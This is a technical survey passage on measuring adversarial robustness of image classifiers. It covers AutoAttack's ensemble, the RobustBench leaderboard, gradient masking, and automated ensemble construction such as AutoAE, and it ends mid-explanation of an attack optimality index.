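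| 6 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% | 33% |

Attacks A and B have the same average, but A fails to break image 4 and B fails to break image 1, so only two images survive both. Attack C breaks no images, so a researcher who tested with C alone would report perfect robustness, and one who averaged the three results would report 67%. Adding C to the ensemble does no harm, though, because an image that A or B has broken still counts as broken regardless of C.

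For the same reason, the worst case can never be higher than the result of the best single attack. Let $r_{i,a}$ be 1 if image $i$ survives attack $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then, over $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a r_{i,a}\;\le\;\min_a\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i,a}$$

The left side is the ensemble's robust accuracy, and the right side is the robust accuracy under the strongest single attack. The two are equal when one attack breaks every image that any of the others breaks. If no two attacks break the same image, the shares of images they break add up. If A and B had each broken three images with no overlap, the worst-case accuracy would have been 0%.

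Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an extreme case with n images and n attacks, where each attack breaks one image that all the others miss. With 100 of each, every attack on its own leaves 99% robust accuracy, and the ensemble leaves 0%. Papers at the time commonly listed a model's error rate under each attack, or picked out the highest one. Goodfellow proposed instead counting an image as an error if any attack breaks it, and called the method "attack bundling". It assumes an attacker who can try every attack and keep whichever result works. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model, but someone who sees the image only at the last moment may not have time.

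An ensemble gains more over a single attack when its attacks fool different images. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting image by image, but they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result, and they warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. Goodfellow found something similar on an MNIST classifier, where combining a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone.

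### Testing 49 published defenses again

The main evidence comes from Croce and Hein's 2020 re-evaluation of published defenses. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the original networks where available and retrained the rest with the released code.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The median reduction was about 4 points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of them. The largest reduction was for an MNIST model, from a published 64.25% to 0%. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a variant of PGD that needs much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Some of the published figures cover only part of a test set, so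 chance may explain differences of a few tenths of a point, but it can't explain the large ones.

Two CIFAR-10 models show how differently the four attacks can behave. Carmon and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained the first with additional unlabeled data. The second uses a defense from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019), in which each layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are largest and make the logits jump. Xiao and colleagues chose this design to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

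| Robust accuracy | Carmon and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 61.74% | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD | 59.54% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 60.12% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% | 18.50% |

On Carmon's network, the ensemble breaks one more of the 10,000 test images than targeted APGD does, an improvement of 0.01 percentage points. The two other attacks that use gradients come within about two points, and Square Attack is clearly the weakest. On the k-winners network, the order is nearly reversed. FAB leaves accuracy at 79.28%, the same as the network's clean accuracy, so it broke no images. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does best by far, but the other attacks break a further 1.94% of the images.

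Tramèr and colleagues found that gradients fail on this defense because, even for perturbations of up to 0.1%, the loss forms flat plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau the search is on. By averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations around each point, they reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defense to 0.16%. Croce and Hein's figure of 18.50% is not directly comparable because they tested a DenseNet-121, but it is probably still much too high. When they ran Square Attack alone with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%.

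On a third CIFAR-10 model, attacks with similar averages succeed on different images. The model, one of two from Wang and Zhang's 2019 work on a variant of adversarial training, has a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Targeted APGD lowers this to 29.73% and FAB to 29.10%, but the ensemble lowers it to 26.93%, because other attacks succeeded on 217 images where FAB failed.

### How badly can one attack fail?

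Croce and Hein compare each model's robust accuracy under a given attack with its robust accuracy under the best single attack. They count the largest gap on any model as that attack's worst failure. The last two columns give the two accuracies used to calculate each gap.

| Attack | Models where it alone beat the published figure | Worst failure, in points | Its result there | Best attack's result there |
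|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Targeted APGD | 45 of 49 | under 12 | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 | 71.43% | 0.53% |

The figure for Square Attack overstates robustness. One model in their appendix has a robust accuracy of 88.55% under Square Attack but only 0.01% under targeted APGD.

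Failures this large would also have put the defenses in the wrong order. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, APGD with cross-entropy gives the highest score to the ResNet-110 with the oversized logits, which AutoAttack reduces to 0% accuracy. Square Attack gives the highest score to another network, which AutoAttack reduces to 0.26%. Carmon's network, which AutoAttack ranks first, would come fifth under cross-entropy and fourth under Square Attack.

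Targeted APGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on 45 of the 49 models, so most of the corrections came from a better attack and had little to do with combining attacks. Compared with the best single attack for each model, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points on 33 of the 49 models. It lowered it by more than one point on only five, and never by more than 2.2. This agrees with the remark by Carlini and colleagues that the strongest attack comes close to the combined result.

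Combining attacks is valuable mainly because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which attack will be the strongest. Targeted APGD was the strongest, or tied for it, on 35 of the 49 models, Square Attack on nine, and FAB on five. Running only targeted APGD would have overstated robust accuracy, compared with the ensemble, by more than one percentage point on 11 models, and by almost 14 points on the k-winners network.

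### Taking AutoAttack apart

Melis and colleagues at the University of Cagliari timed AutoAttack's attacks as part of an ablation study, which tests how much each component contributes. Three of their four CIFAR-10 models were adversarially trained: a WideResNet-28-10 and a PreActResNet-18, both trained with extra images from generative models, and a vision transformer called XCiT-L12. The fourth was a ResNet-18 with the k-winners defense. They limited perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, but tested the k-winners model only in ℓ∞.

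They added the attacks one at a time in AutoAttack's usual order. They also switched two features on and off: random starting points and expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT averages gradients over several runs of the model. This gave 32 configurations for each adversarially trained model and 16 for the k-winners model. The table gives the ℓ∞ ASR with both features off, as a share of all 1,000 images.

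| Attacks so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | k-winners ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three adversarially trained models, targeted APGD added 1.5 to 3.6 points, and the attacks run after it added a single image on one model. In ℓ2, targeted APGD added 1.1 to 1.8 points, while FAB and Square Attack added nothing. Yet on the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack accounted for 78% of the forward and backward passes. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for when an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

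Random starts and EOT never changed the final ASR by more than 0.3 points, and sometimes lowered it. This is expected for EOT, because the four models are deterministic. Repeated runs on the same image give the same gradient, so EOT has no randomness to average out. The result therefore doesn't show whether EOT helps against randomized defenses, which are the reason evaluators use it.

The case for dropping FAB is weaker than it looks from the table. The attacks ran in a fixed order, so the experiment measured what FAB adds after both APGD attacks, which is little evidence of FAB's own strength. In the 2020 re-evaluation, FAB was usually within a percentage point of targeted APGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, so it adds nothing there because it breaks the same images. The only masked model in the ablation uses the defense on which FAB failed completely in 2020, but FAB was the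 strongest of the four attacks on five other models in that re-evaluation. Some researchers leave FAB out, as in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Omitting it is reasonable for models similar to the first three in the table, but riskier for a new kind of defense.

The ablation also doesn't test whether the cross-entropy attack is necessary, since every configuration ran that attack first. In 2020 it was not the strongest attack on any of the 49 deterministic models, but Croce and Hein kept it partly because it gave the best results on randomized defenses.

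### Would more gradient attacks help?

AutoAttack's redundancy on ordinary models could mean that its attacks succeed on nearly every vulnerable image, or that they all miss the same ones. Testing a much wider range of attacks helps distinguish between these explanations. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in *AttackBench*. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and used these to draw a curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes to this combined one, with 100% meaning that the two are identical.

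No attack scored 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as an argument for combining attacks. A perfect score would require an attack to match or beat every competitor on every image, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than the fact that every attack fell short. The shortfall was small for ℓ∞, where the best attack, a targeted version of APGD, scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the best score was 92.9%, which leaves more room for a combination to help.

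In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between the norms. They assembled larger ensembles of gradient attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to choose the attacks. On average, the new ensembles were 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack at its usual ℓ∞ budgets and 1.5 points stronger at its usual ℓ2 budgets. On one ImageNet model, they lowered robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget from 20.3% to 15.5%.

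However, none of those 13 models was trained for ℓ2 robustness. On four other CIFAR-10 models in the study that were trained for it, the largest ensemble did no better than AutoAttack. Similarly, in the 2020 results, the full ensemble scored exactly the same as targeted APGD alone on all six ℓ2-trained models. Gradient attacks seem to succeed on mostly the same images when the perturbation is the kind a model was trained to resist, and to differ more when it is another kind.

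### Paying for protection against masking

For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model attacked under the norm it was trained against, targeted APGD alone gives nearly the same robustness estimate as the full AutoAttack ensemble. The other attacks mainly guard against misleading gradients, and more gradient attacks would not provide the same protection. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles, which contain no gradient-free attack, cannot faithfully evaluate defenses that rely on gradient masking.

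Whether the full ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on what is being tested. The 13 defenses that lost more than ten points in 2020 had mostly appeared at leading conferences, and their designers generally believed they had tested them properly, so a reviewer who knows only a new defense's published score has good reason to run the full ensemble. Someone comparing twenty versions of the same adversarial training method can run the two APGD attacks on all of them and the full ensemble only on the final choice.

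Adversarial training alone does not justify skipping Square Attack, though. In the 2020 re-evaluation, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth. One of the eight was the standard adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, which had 88.56% robust accuracy under Square Attack and 90.57% under each APGD attack. Such a result is a sign of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues advise checking for it on individual images as well as in the averages. The ablation covered only CIFAR-10, so it could not have shown Square Attack's advantage on MNIST.

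That advice also suggests running Square Attack on just a sample of the images that survive APGD, which takes less compute. On the k-winners model in the ablation, Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 survivors, so a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem. On Mądry's MNIST network, the full ensemble broke only about 2% of the images that survived targeted APGD. A sample of 20 would probably have contained none of these, and an evaluator would need about 150 images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

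## When can a score from a fixed ensemble be trusted?

AutoAttack became the standard test largely through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. To be listed, designers must publish a paper and share their trained network, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. An older project, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to attack them, but according to Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, volunteers didn't do this often enough to keep it up to date.

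Ranking models with one fixed test makes sense only if the test works about equally well on all of them. The leaderboard therefore admits only classifiers that meet three conditions.

### Which models the leaderboard admits

To be admitted, a classifier must generally have nonzero gradients. If a model rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, a slight change to the input usually leaves its output the same, so the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack have no gradient to follow. Square Attack still works because it doesn't use gradients, but such attacks usually find fewer adversarial examples. An evaluator can often get around a step like rounding with BPDA, which replaces the step with a simple function when computing gradients, but someone has to choose that function for each defense.

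The forward pass, the computation from picture to label, must be deterministic. A randomized model can give the same picture different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy has to be redefined. Randomness also makes gradients and output scores noisy, which weakens attacks that rely on either. Averaging over several runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT) often helps, but not always enough.

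For the score to be trusted, the forward pass also can't contain an optimization loop. Some defenses run a search for every new image, such as a search for the closest image that a generative model can produce. Computing the gradient then requires differentiating through the whole search, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation, so testing these defenses usually requires hand-designed losses.

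Most purification defenses break at least one of these conditions. Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the image and then remove it, and some others run an optimization loop. RobustBench therefore has no standard score for most of them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather exclude some defenses than list scores that might be far too high. They say they will lift the conditions if a reliable standard test for such defenses appears.

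The ban on randomness applies even though AutoAttack seemed to do well on randomized defenses in 2020. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such defenses, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the defense's original paper, by more than 10 points in seven of them. In one case, robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. But a score can be lower than the published one and still be much too high. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a simple randomized ensemble of classifiers on which AutoAttack fails. Gradient masking in the individual classifiers defeats the gradient attacks, and the randomness weakens attacks that don't use gradients, which AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses leaves out anyway.

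### The leaderboard in 2026

The table shows the three highest-ranked models for each dataset under an ℓ∞ budget. The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026, and the ImageNet figures are from the documentation for Croce and colleagues' code. As of August 2025, that code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Year of paper |
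|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 2024 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, MIMIR training | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, from a 2023 comparison of robust models | 78.92% | 59.56% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% | 2024 |

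The CIFAR-10 leader is a large convolutional network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. Attacks still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Progress has been considerable, though, and Carmon's network, which came first in the 2020 re-evaluation with 59.53%, is now in 36th place. On ImageNet, first and second place are separated by six of the 5,000 images tested, so their order means little.

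The leaderboard has also stopped growing. *VanillaBench* (2026), which appeared in July, counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, the newest from 2024. Later models that are not on the list may be more robust than its current leader.

### What later attacks changed

For each model, RobustBench gives the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any reported attack has produced. It ranks models by best known robust accuracy. The two figures are identical for 82 of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, though often this may only mean that nobody has reported a stronger attack.

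The other 16 are more informative. Eleven are ordinary adversarially trained networks whose designers combined AutoAttack with another gradient attack, MultiTargeted. The extra attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five have an unusual component, and their scores fell further.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the score | Same network without the component |
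|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts | not listed |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer attack from the original network | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on the network of Peng et al. | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | Its designers' adaptive evaluation | not applicable |

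MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, reduces small variations of the network's internal features around their average, on the theory that these variations matter little for ordinary accuracy but help an attacker. This also weakens the gradient, because a feature that doesn't respond to small changes passes no gradient back to the pixels. That is probably why BPDA helped so much.

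With AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.0 points to the robust accuracy of Peng's network and 1.6 points to that of the WideResNet-94-16, which would have put the modified WideResNet first on the leaderboard. After the attacks with BPDA, both modified networks scored lower than the originals, by 2.1 and 0.6 points. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where the modified network's robust accuracy on RobustBench fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original's 42.66%.

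The stable neural ODE adds a block to an existing network that computes its output by solving a differential equation. It seemed to gain 4.7 points over the original network. Evaluators only had to run APGD on the original network and test the resulting images on the new one to bring its score down to 2.4 points below the original.

These comparisons no longer show a gain from the components, but they don't prove that the components do harm. All the figures are upper bounds, and the plain networks have not faced equally specialized attacks, so a difference of 0.6 points could disappear. The drop was smaller for MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, mainly to raise clean accuracy. It lost less than half a point under the attack its designers had adapted to it.

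For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the AutoAttack score seems to be stable to within a tenth or two of a point. It could still be too high, because MultiTargeted and APGD are similar attacks and could miss the same images. A stricter check is possible for one CIFAR-10 network, whose designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness. The proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the score is at most 0.4 points too high. But the network is small and classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so it may be a poor guide to the leading models.

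### AutoAttack's warnings

AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks since September 2021, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Croce and colleagues describe warnings for models that violate the leaderboard's conditions, and another for suspicious results:

- Zero gradients mean that the gradient attacks may have failed only because they had nothing to follow.
- A random forward pass means that the standard version is unsuitable, since one successful or failed run may not be repeatable.
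- An optimization loop at test time means that the attacks may not have had a usable gradient of the whole defense.
- If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the gradients may be misleading.

The last threshold is 20 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues added this warning after studying the k-winners network, where Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 points.

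The final score can still be good when the warning appears. The warning would very likely have appeared for the MNIST network with a proven lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy. Targeted APGD left that network at 94.88%, but the full ensemble came within 0.64 points of the bound because Square Attack corrected most of the overestimate it exposed.

More seriously, the warning can fail to appear. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the k-winners network and the stable neural ODE, but not for either MeanSparse network. It lists the status of about a third of the models as unknown. The missing MeanSparse warnings are understandable because Square Attack is usually weak on robust networks, so gradient attacks can lose a few points to mild masking and still find almost everything that a random search would. A warning also helps only if the evaluator notices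 it, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* calls it easy to miss.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A defense can fit a fixed test too closely even if its designer is honest. Suppose a designer has two versions of a defense. The first has a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for another 0.5% of images, so it scores 60.5%. The second has a true robust accuracy of 58%, but AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for another 4%, so it scores 62%. The designer picks the second version because it scores higher, even though it is less robust. The more versions people try, the more likely they are to end up with one whose weaknesses the test happens to miss.

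Tramèr and colleagues think no automatic test can replace an adaptive attack, because a good attack depends on how the particular defense works. They consider AutoAttack a strong baseline, but point out that it left the k-winners defense with about 19% robust accuracy, while their own attack reduced this to almost zero. Their attacks also beat AutoAttack on ME-Net and at least two other defenses.

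They also object that many defenses don't fit the kind of model AutoAttack is designed to attack. Of the 13 defenses they broke, five try to detect and reject adversarial examples. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and the detector together, and the hard part is finding a loss function for doing both. AutoAttack has no such loss and no obvious way to construct one.

Their most direct argument is a recipe for an ineffective defense that AutoAttack can't break. It starts with a defense on which FAB and Square Attack already fail, as often happens when a defense is random, and adds a step that masks gradients, such as rounding, to stop PGD. None of AutoAttack's attacks would then work, although an attacker who knew about the rounding could easily get around it. The leaderboard's conditions rule out the obvious versions of this recipe but didn't exclude MeanSparse, which suggests that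 a defense can satisfy the conditions and still mask its gradients somewhat.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and never claimed it was the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues call adaptive attacks complementary to it. They favor a fixed test mostly because adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and because different people design them for different defenses, which makes the results hard to compare. They believe one can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks in most cases, if the models meet the three conditions. They also invite outside attacks, which produced the corrected scores on the leaderboard.

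The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Tramèr and colleagues say that adversarial training usually needs no adaptive attack, because it doesn't change how the finished network computes its answer. These are the models whose leaderboard scores have hardly moved. Adaptive evaluations can also be unreliable. The designers of nearly all of the 13 broken defenses had already run one, and a weak adaptive attack can be worse than AutoAttack.

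It seems reasonable to trust a fixed score for comparing ordinary adversarially trained networks, at least when their scores differ by more than a few tenths of a point. If the designer has added a component to an existing robust network, a gain in the AutoAttack score is weak evidence until someone has attacked the component directly. Transferring adversarial examples from the unmodified network is an easy first attempt, and it lowered the score of the stable neural ODE by seven points.

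Even an accurate score covers only one norm and one perturbation budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* questions whether such a score is a good indicator for practical applications, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

### Screening for gradient masking first

If masking is the main reason fixed scores go wrong, it would help to detect it before spending hours on attacks. *Auto-ART*, a testing framework released in April 2026 by the independent researcher Abhijit Talluri, tries to do this. It starts with two quick measurements and changes which attacks it runs if they suggest a problem.

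One measurement, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), uses the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The framework averages the features of each class to find the class's center, then computes

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{inter}} - d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}}$$

where $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between the centers of different classes and $d_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance from an image to the center of its own class. Negative values count as 0. If the centers are 10 units apart on average and the images lie 3 units from their own centers, RDI is 0.7. A high value means that the classes form compact, well-separated groups.

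The other measurement, FOSC, is the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the image. A value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. The framework can combine this sign with two others, a large gap between white-box and black-box attacks and a gradient that changes a lot when the image receives slight noise. It then reports masking if at least two of the three are present.

Talluri tested the screening on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. RDI ranked them much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, so about four of the 45 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The measurement took about 12 seconds of GPU time per model, which Talluri reports as 30 times faster than AutoAttack. In a separate test on 12 configurations with known masking, the full screening detected 11 (92%). Without FOSC, it detected eight (67%).

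These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Talluri chose the FOSC threshold to reach 92% on those same 12 configurations and acknowledges tuning the thresholds on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The detection rate therefore measures how well the method fits known cases, and there is no independent test on new ones. Among the ten leaderboard models, FOSC flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. RobustBench lists no stronger attack against either, so both flags could be false alarms.

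Several of the ten models also have labels that don't match their leaderboard scores. The table lists a network from Pang et al. at 71.07%, but the leaderboard gives that score to the network from Peng et al. and 63.35% to Pang's. One passage says AutoAttack takes about 360 seconds per model, while the runtime table lists 5,420 seconds for a large network, which would make RDI several hundred times faster instead of 30.

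The formulas for RDI and FOSC give reasons to doubt both scores. RDI uses only unattacked images, so it can't directly detect whether a small perturbation would move an image into another class's group. An ordinary undefended network might also form compact groups and score well, and none of the ten tested models was undefended. FOSC flags long gradients, but masking often makes gradients vanish. On a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so FOSC would probably be close to 0 and give no warning. AutoAttack's simple check for zero gradients is better suited to that case.

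## Can a better ensemble be built automatically?

Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's four attacks and their iteration counts by hand, but an algorithm could also make these choices. It would select attacks from a pool, and the number of iterations for each, so that together they fool the classifier on as many images as possible within a limit on computation. This problem is NP-hard, so existing methods look for a good solution instead of the best one.

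In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Mao, Chen and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines promising candidates, to search for chains of attacks that were both strong and fast. Each attack in a chain starts from the perturbed picture that the previous one produced. According to *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), this method improved on AutoAttack by up to 1%. The user still has to set the length of the chain and decide how much strength to trade for speed.

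### AutoAE: the most gain per iteration

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, went back to running the attacks separately, as AutoAttack does. Their algorithm, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble $E$. For every attack $a$ in the pool and every permitted number of iterations $t$, it computes

$$\frac{Q(E + \langle a, t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}$$

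where $Q(E)$ is the share of images that $E$ breaks. AutoAE adds the pair with the highest value and repeats this until no addition would break another image, or until the best addition would exceed the limit on iterations. If the same attack ends up in the ensemble twice, AutoAE drops the shorter run.

For example, suppose attack A breaks 30 out of 100 images in 50 iterations, attack B breaks 40 in 100, and attack C breaks 20 in 50. AutoAE picks A first, because it breaks 0.6 images per iteration and the others each break 0.4. If A has already broken 25 of the 40 images B breaks and 18 of the 20 C breaks, then B would add 15 images (0.15 per iteration) and C only 2 (0.04), so AutoAE picks B next.

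The gain from adding an attack can only shrink as the ensemble grows, since other attacks may already have broken the same images. A function with this property is called submodular, and it allows a comparison with the best possible ensemble of the same total length. Suppose the best ensemble would break 40 images in 1,000 iterations, and AutoAE has broken 10 so far. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would break at least 30 more, or 0.03 per iteration. At least one of its attacks must then gain 0.03 per iteration or more when added alone, and AutoAE's next choice is at least as good as that one. In general, if $T$ is the total number of iterations and $Q^*$ is the best possible success rate, a choice that uses $t$ iterations closes at least a fraction $t/T$ of the remaining gap:

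$$Q^* - Q_{\text{after}} \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\big(Q^* - Q_{\text{before}}\big)$$

After $T$ iterations, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of the original gap remains, so AutoAE breaks at least 63% as many images as the best ensemble would.

That guarantee is loose for a measuring tool. If the best ensemble breaks 40 images out of 100, AutoAE might break only 26 and report a robust accuracy of 74% instead of 60%. The guarantee also applies only to the attacks in the pool and to the model and images used to build the ensemble. The main evidence for AutoAE is how its ensembles perform on other models.

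### Results on 45 defenses

Liu and colleagues used AutoAE to build one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 from a pool of 11 gradient attacks, including versions of APGD and FAB. To see whether the ensembles would also work on stronger models, they built them on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench lists. The ℓ∞ ensemble contains four attacks and uses 633 iterations in total, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks use up to 1,900.

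They then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 defenses from RobustBench. The table compares the resulting robust accuracies with AutoAttack's, in percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | Defenses | Lower than AutoAttack | Median reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 0.00 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
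| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

AutoAE never measured a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. On 29 of the 45 defenses, its figure was also below the lowest robust accuracy known at the time, though for 22 of these the difference was fewer than ten of the 10,000 test images. On only one network did another ensemble beat AutoAE, by two images, and that ensemble was a chain that Mao's method had built for that network. On CIFAR-10, AutoAE mainly saves computation and confirms that AutoAttack's scores for adversarially trained networks are close to what other gradient attacks can achieve, but its improvements on ImageNet are large enough to matter.

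Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ at the time. They reported that it lowered robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general ensemble. The lower figure is hard to believe, because the new ensemble has 664 iterations and draws on the same pool of attacks, and three of its four attacks are also in the general ensemble. RobustBench also lists no comparable drop for any ordinary adversarially trained network.

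All 11 attacks need gradients, so AutoAE had no substitute for Square Attack, and its ensembles offer little protection against gradient masking. A wider search may do better. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* also searches over loss functions and ways of processing the network, and reports 3% to 50% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models.

### One budget or a whole curve

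AutoAE chooses attacks for one perturbation budget, and the best ensemble at ε = 8/255 may not be the best at 4/255. The ranking of models by robustness may also change with ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing the score at a single ε with a curve that covers every ε.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed that the ranking of classifiers can depend on the perturbation budget ε. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. At ε = 1/255, adversarial training gave the highest robust accuracy, 62%, while training on a provable bound gave 57%. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training came last of the four robust methods with 8%, and training on a provable bound came first with 27%. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, there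 are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

Some of their curves for other datasets bend near the budget used in training, possibly because training pushed the decision boundary only just past that budget. A score at that budget can't show this. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they checked from three leading conferences reported results at only one budget.

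AutoAttack must be run separately at each ε to draw what Scionis and colleagues call the robustness-perturbation curve. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB gives the whole curve in one run because it searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack in a pool finds for each picture, as Cinà and colleagues do in their AttackBench comparison. The curve drawn from these perturbations is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robustness that the pool can produce. The table shows a made-up example with three correctly classified pictures and two attacks. Perturbation sizes are in ℓ∞ levels, so 8 means 8/255.

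| | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Picture 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2.5 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 5 | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Average size, with 8 as the maximum | 5.33 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| Attack Optimality Index | 73% | 82% | 100% |

Attack A is stronger at a budget of 2.5 levels and B at 5, so testing at a single ε could favor either one. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) compares an attack's whole curve with the frontier:

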